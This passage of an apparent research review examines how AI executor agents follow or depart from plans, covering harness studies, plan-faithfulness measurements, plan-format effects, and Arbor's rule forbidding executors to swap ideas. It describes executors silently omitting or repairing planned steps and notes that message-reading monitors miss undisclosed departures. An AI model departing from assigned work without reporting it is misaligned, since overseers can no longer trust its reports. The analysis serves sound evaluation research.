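The three studies don't isolate this factor, though, because the Brainfuck guide was also more general than the other plans and the language was less familiar. A direct test is to give Sonnet a separate written plan for each Brainfuck problem, still without code. If it solved many more than 12, that would mean the guide was too general, and if it didn't, that would mean the plan leaves too much to build. The reverse test is to give the small Qwen coder one general guide to software repair instead of a plan for each fault. If the benefit disappeared, that would again point to generality.

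An executor that fails an implementation test with a half-page plan may succeed with the same plan and a few hundred lines of helper code. A benchmark that supplies the direction therefore measures implementation at one particular level of help.

### More machinery around the same model

An executor's software framework, or harness, can also do part of its work. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) measured which parts of a harness matter on MLE-bench while keeping the model, hardware and time the same. Most of the tests used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, with one GPU.

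The study first compared two ways of producing a solution within six hours. In one, the model received a description of the task and its data and had to write a whole program in a single reply. If the program crashed, the model received the error message and tried again. In the other, the model worked as a coding agent that could open files, run commands and debug as it went. The coding agent did much better, which was by far the largest effect in the study, and even Gemma 4, a weaker model, did better as a coding agent.

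This makes it more likely that the one-shot patching system caused many of GPT-5's failures in Si and colleagues' study.

The team then tested whether a rule for choosing which earlier solution to build on improves results over 24 hours. One rule always continued from the latest solution, another continued from the best so far, a third balanced promising solutions against neglected ones, and a fourth made independent attempts and kept the best. The largest gap, between the third and fourth rules, was 2.7 percentile points (interval −1.4 to 6.6), where the percentile is the share of human competitors the agent beat. None of the differences was significant.

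Brilliantov and colleagues' simpler agent, Malena, made all these choices itself in one long session. It won medals significantly more often than any of the four rules, but its percentile was not clearly better than those of the second and third rules. The team then added helpers to Malena. The table shows the medal rate on 14 tasks for the solution the agent chose to submit and for the best solution it produced.

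| Version | Chosen solution | Best solution |
|---|---|---|
| Malena alone | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| With subagents to delegate work to | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Three copies in parallel | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three copies that exchange messages | 33.3% | 53.0% |

None of the additions significantly improved the result, and exchanging messages clearly lowered the medal rate. Brilliantov and colleagues also compared Malena with four published harnesses, some of which used elaborate teams of agents, on two benchmarks. No harness beat it with any of the strongest models. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one harness scored higher on average, though its interval overlapped Malena's. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training models as coding agents now gives them much of what harness designers used to build by hand, and that weaker models still benefit from a fixed workflow. That could be why Foster and colleagues,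 who used a 27-billion-parameter model, saw a gain when they improved how their agent picked its next step.

In each comparison, one model both chose the direction and carried it out, so the study varied how planning was organised but not how good the planner was. The result is therefore not evidence that planning matters little. The version with subagents comes closest to separating planner from executor, but the same model filled both roles. In TasteVal, splitting the work between copies of one model also made little difference, while changing the planner made a very large difference.

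The coding-agent environment improves planning as well as implementation. An agent that can open the data and run code makes fewer mistakes and also learns which ideas are worth trying. Astra's plans improved in this way once it could work with the data.

The table also contains evidence that judgment matters. Three copies exchanging messages won medals 22 percentage points less often than Malena alone, but the best solutions they produced were only 7 points behind. The other 15 points came from submitting the wrong solution. Deciding which result to trust is part of direction choice, and the agents did it worse when they had more candidates from more sources. The four search rules also differed in how much they lost by submitting something other than their best solution. Independent attempts lost 6.8 percentile points and Malena lost 1.9, possibly because Malena used the same validation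 procedure throughout its session.

The intervals are also wide enough to include moderate effects. The team calculated them by resampling repeated runs on a fixed set of tasks, so they don't account for how much the results might vary on other tasks. A more direct test of planning would keep Malena as the executor and have a stronger model decide what to try next.

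## When the executor departs from the plan

Giving Malena a stronger planner would be a fair test only if Malena followed the plan. Every design that separates the two roles relies on this assumption, which an executor can break in three ways. It can omit or simplify part of the plan, silently repair a poor plan with its own judgment, or respond to the plan's wording and format instead of its content.

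### How each departure biases the result

Let *q* be the score that a plan would get from an executor that followed it completely. Suppose the actual executor follows a share *f* of the plan and replaces the rest with something of its own that would score *d*. As a rough model, the result is

$$S = f\,q + (1-f)\,d$$

The table applies this to a strong planner, whose plans are worth 80, and a weak planner, whose plans are worth 40. The last two rows subtract 15 points for a format the executor handles badly.

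| What the executor does | Strong planner | Weak planner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows both plans completely | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Omits half of each plan and uses a default worth 30 | 55 | 35 | 20 |
| Replaces half of the weak plan with its own idea, worth 70 | 80 | 55 | 25 |
| Handles the strong planner's format badly | 65 | 40 | 25 |
| Handles the weak planner's format badly | 80 | 25 | 55 |

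When the executor skips steps, planners usually look worse and more alike than they are. The bias is larger if the executor follows short plans more closely than long ones. If it followed 30% of the strong planner's long plans and 90% of the weak planner's short ones, the scores would be 45 and 39, and planning would seem to matter little. Skipping a step raises a score only when that step would have done harm.

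Silent repair makes weak planners look better than they are, which shrinks the measured gap between them and strong planners. In TasteVal, GPT-5 had a compute multiplier of 0.12 when it directed Opus 4.8, while Opus 4.8 had 0.84 when it directed itself. A Coder that quietly replaced GPT-5's ideas with its own could therefore have raised GPT-5's score about sevenfold. Strong executors are probably the most likely to do this. In the GPU-kernel study, empty boilerplate plans mainly hurt the weaker models, which suggests that the stronger ones could manage without a real plan.

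Sensitivity to format can bias the result in either direction, because it favours whichever planner happens to write in a way that suits the executor. Repeating the experiment doesn't remove this bias, since the executor has the same sensitivity in every run.

### Whether agents carry out their own plans

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents depart from a plan. It used ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation), Mind2Web and WebArena (tasks on websites), and SWE-bench Verified (500 real software faults). In the main condition, a model wrote a plan and then carried it out in a standard loop of choosing an action and reading the result. The model could see its plan throughout, but nothing forced it to follow the plan.

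The model also had to declare which of four types of plan it was using. A *predefined* plan is a fixed list of steps. A *sequential* plan proceeds one step at a time and can change along the way. A *hierarchical* plan divides the task into subgoals, and a *search* plan compares several alternatives.

To measure structural faithfulness, a rule-based program matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions. A run passed only if the program found every step in the planned order, though extra actions in between were allowed. An agent that planned to fetch a mug from a countertop could look at a second countertop on the way and still pass. The table shows the share of runs that passed.

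| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1%.

Longer plans passed much less often on ALFWorld, at 5% to 21% for six or seven steps compared with 37% to 50% for four or five. Some of this decline is unavoidable with an all-or-nothing measure, because an agent that completes each step with probability *r* completes all *n* steps with probability *rⁿ*. DeepSeek's 36.7% on the shorter plans implies that *r* is about 0.80, which predicts about 23% for the longer ones, close to the actual 21.4%. The same calculation predicts 36% for Gemma, but the actual figure was 4.8%. Gemma's longer plans were probably often hierarchical,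 a type it almost never followed.

These figures probably overstate how often agents ignored their plans. Oota and colleagues define a sequential plan as one that the agent may revise, yet their program marked a run as a failure if it didn't complete the original steps in order. An agent that sensibly changed its plan after finding an empty cupboard would fail. The label is also hard to apply. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on 71% of them, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.35. The program's agreement with each person was similar (0.31 and 0.34), so it is no worse than a person at applying the label, but neither is reliable.

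Oota and colleagues also measured *plan adherence*, the share of planned steps that the agent completed within its budget. Each type of plan had its own executor, whose software enforces the plan's structure. On ALFWorld, adherence was 100% for sequential plans, 86% to 93% for predefined plans and 79% to 85% for hierarchical ones. The perfect score for sequential plans may mean little, because that executor rewrites the rest of its plan as it goes.

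On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 steps, and the executor completed about two of them. Yet the hierarchical executor fixed 44.2% of the faults, more than any of the other three executors. A high success rate with a plan therefore doesn't show that the executor carried it out, or that the unfinished steps were good.

### Better plans or more attempts

Enforcing a plan's structure helped much more than showing the plan to the agent. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek succeeded on 44.0% of tasks with no plan, 48.0% with a plan it was free to ignore and 91.8% when the search executor enforced the plan. Anyone who compared planners in the standard loop would probably have concluded that plans hardly matter.

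The search executor also gets several attempts per task: it carries out about three plans, and a model picks the best result. On ALFWorld, three attempts without plans, with the best picked the same way, raised DeepSeek's score only to 52.6%, so extra attempts explain little of the gain there. On SWE-bench Verified, however, three attempts without plans did as well as search.

Extra attempts also explain most of the apparent benefit of choosing the right type of plan for each task. Oota and colleagues ran all four executors on every task and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded, which shows what a perfect chooser could achieve. This beat the best single executor on every benchmark. For Gemma on ALFWorld, it solved 84.1% of tasks, compared with 60.0% for the best single executor.

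The perfect chooser gets four chances to succeed, and an agent's results can vary between runs. When the team ran Gemma's best executor three times and counted any success, it solved 81.3% of tasks. This cut the advantage of perfect choice from 24.1 points to 2.7, so retrying explained 89% of the original gap. Across ten combinations of model and benchmark, retrying explained at least 87% of the gap in task success in nine and 65% in the other. In five of the ten, three runs of the best executor did better than the perfect chooser.

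The comparison makes retrying look stronger where search was the best executor, because each retry included about three attempts of its own. This doesn't apply to Gemma on ALFWorld, where the hierarchical executor was best.

The models' choices of plan type showed no sign of skill. Shuffling a model's choices at random among the tasks left its expected success about the same. The models' ratings of the written plans also barely predicted success on ALFWorld, with correlations no larger than 0.18.

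The main limitation is that these were household, web and repair tasks, which take an agent at most a few dozen actions. A research plan takes longer to carry out and gives the agent more chances to depart from it, but the plan's steps are also harder to match to actions, so this method would be difficult to apply to research.

### The same plan types in four formats

*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović et al., 2026) tested how much the format of a plan affects the result. It used 158 WebArena tasks that five models had failed in all 25 attempts without a separate plan. A planner saw the goal and a screenshot of the first page, then wrote one plan as a numbered list of subgoals, a checklist of requirements, pseudocode or a short narrative. An executor then had up to 30 actions to complete the task.

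Three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash) served as planners and executors in all nine combinations, with five runs per task. Zambrano and colleagues split the success rate into two parts:

$$\text{success rate} = \text{achievement rate} \times \text{consistency}$$

The achievement rate is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in five runs, and consistency is how often it succeeded on those tasks. Averaging their results over all the other conditions shows how much each choice mattered:

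| What changes | Achievement rate, worst to best | Success rate, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Format (four options) | 5.1% to 6.3% | 2.5% to 3.5% |
| Planner (three options) | 5.5% to 6.5% | 2.7% to 3.0% |
| Executor (three options) | 4.5% to 7.9% | 2.2% to 4.1% |

Changing the format affected the achievement rate about as much as changing the planning model did, and it affected the success rate more. But the effects of both the format and the planning model were tiny. One task is worth 0.6 points of achievement rate, so the best and worst formats differ by about two tasks out of 158. Zambrano and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and differences this small could easily be noise. Changing the executor had the largest effect on both rates.

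The differences were larger within single combinations, up to 4.5 points between formats and 5.0 between planners. Format could change which planner looked better. With Gemini as the executor, GPT-4.1 mini's plans scored 10.7% and Gemini's 5.7% when both planners wrote numbered lists, but 7.0% and 8.2% when both wrote pseudocode. Checklists were the best format with Qwen as the executor and the worst with GPT-4.1 mini.

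The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of format, because the planner wrote a new plan for each format and may have included different steps in a checklist than in a narrative. A cleaner test would have another model translate one plan into all four formats. The models are also more than a year old, and newer executors may be less sensitive to format.

Agents without a separate plan had failed all 25 attempts at each of these 158 tasks, so Zambrano and colleagues credit planning for all 45 that at least one planning configuration solved. But the planning configurations together made about 195 attempts at each task. An agent with a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt would fail 25 times in a row 78% of the time, and would succeed at least once in 195 attempts 86% of the time. Some of the 45 successes may therefore reflect extra attempts, as in Oota and colleagues' study.

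Having a single writer prepare all the plans, as in the plan transplant and the Stanford trial, can help guard against format effects. The writer may still describe some plans better than others.

### Instructions that fix the idea

The simplest protection against silent repair is to forbid it. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Arbor, a research system built on this principle. A coordinator keeps a tree of hypotheses, with broad directions near the root and specific changes at the ends of the branches. It assigns each change to a new executor, which works on its own copy of the code.

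The executor's prompt calls the direction of the idea "non-negotiable". The executor may choose the implementation details, but it must report the important ones and may not substitute a fundamentally different approach. If the idea does badly after an honest attempt, the executor must report that as the finding. Jin and colleagues set these rules because, if an executor changed the idea whenever the score stalled, the score would no longer be evidence about the idea the coordinator assigned.

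The executor can still fix its own code. It repeats the experiment until the program runs and uses the new code, or until it reaches a limit on attempts. This guards against a common mistake, where an agent adds a feature but never switches it on. The system gives executors no tools to change the tree, read one another's work or run the final test. Withholding these tools is a stronger restriction than an instruction because it works even if the model doesn't follow instructions.

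The rule against changing the idea depends on the executor following it. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents gradually neglected their instructions during long runs, and Oota and colleagues' agents often departed from plans they could see. Jin and colleagues tested Arbor without its tree and without the lessons it passes between experiments, but these tests kept the executor's rules, so they don't show how much the rules help.

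The line between an idea and its implementation is also unclear. The prompt lets the executor choose the "specific architecture, hyperparameters, code placement", but the goal of one of Arbor's tasks is to improve a model's architecture and training settings. One idea was to test three lengths for the last phase of training. If the executor picks the lengths, it makes part of the research decision. Executors also write the lesson that the coordinator takes from each experiment, so they do some of the interpreting. Arbor's split is therefore good for keeping track of ideas, but less suitable for measuring the coordinator's skill alone.

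### Checking what the executor did

Monitors that read the messages between planner and executor, as in TasteVal, catch only problems that appear in the text, such as a vague request or unwanted research advice. They would miss an executor that skips a step without mentioning it.

Reviewers who rate faithfulness, as in the Stanford trial, can notice when a finished paper describes a different method from the proposal, but they depend on what the paper discloses. A single rating also doesn't separate a missing step from an added improvement, although the two bias the result in different ways. Such ratings are noisy too, as the disagreements between rTaste's auditors showed.

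Audits of the code can catch both omissions and undisclosed repairs, because the auditor sees the code that ran. They work best when the plan gives exact settings, since the auditor can't tell a departure from a reasonable interpretation of a vague plan. An audit of the code alone also won't show that a program crashed halfway through or used the wrong data.

How the experimenter handles a departure also matters. AIM's auditor rewrites the idea to match the code, which is sensible for a system meant to learn from every result. In a test of planning skill, doing so would credit the planner with the executor's idea. Discarding the run avoids this, but it removes more runs from planners with complicated ideas, which biases the average over completed ideas. Having the executor retry the original plan is probably best when computing time allows.

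The scores provide another check on silent repair, because a strong executor that fixed weak plans would do well with them. When Astra implemented Luna's designs, its score fell to within half a point of Luna's, and Opus 4.8 did far worse under GPT-5's direction than under its own, so neither executor can have done much repair. Low scores can't rule out omission, since leaving out useful steps would also lower them. To check for omission, an experimenter could give one plan to two executors and compare their outputs, as Chen and colleagues did in the plan transplant.
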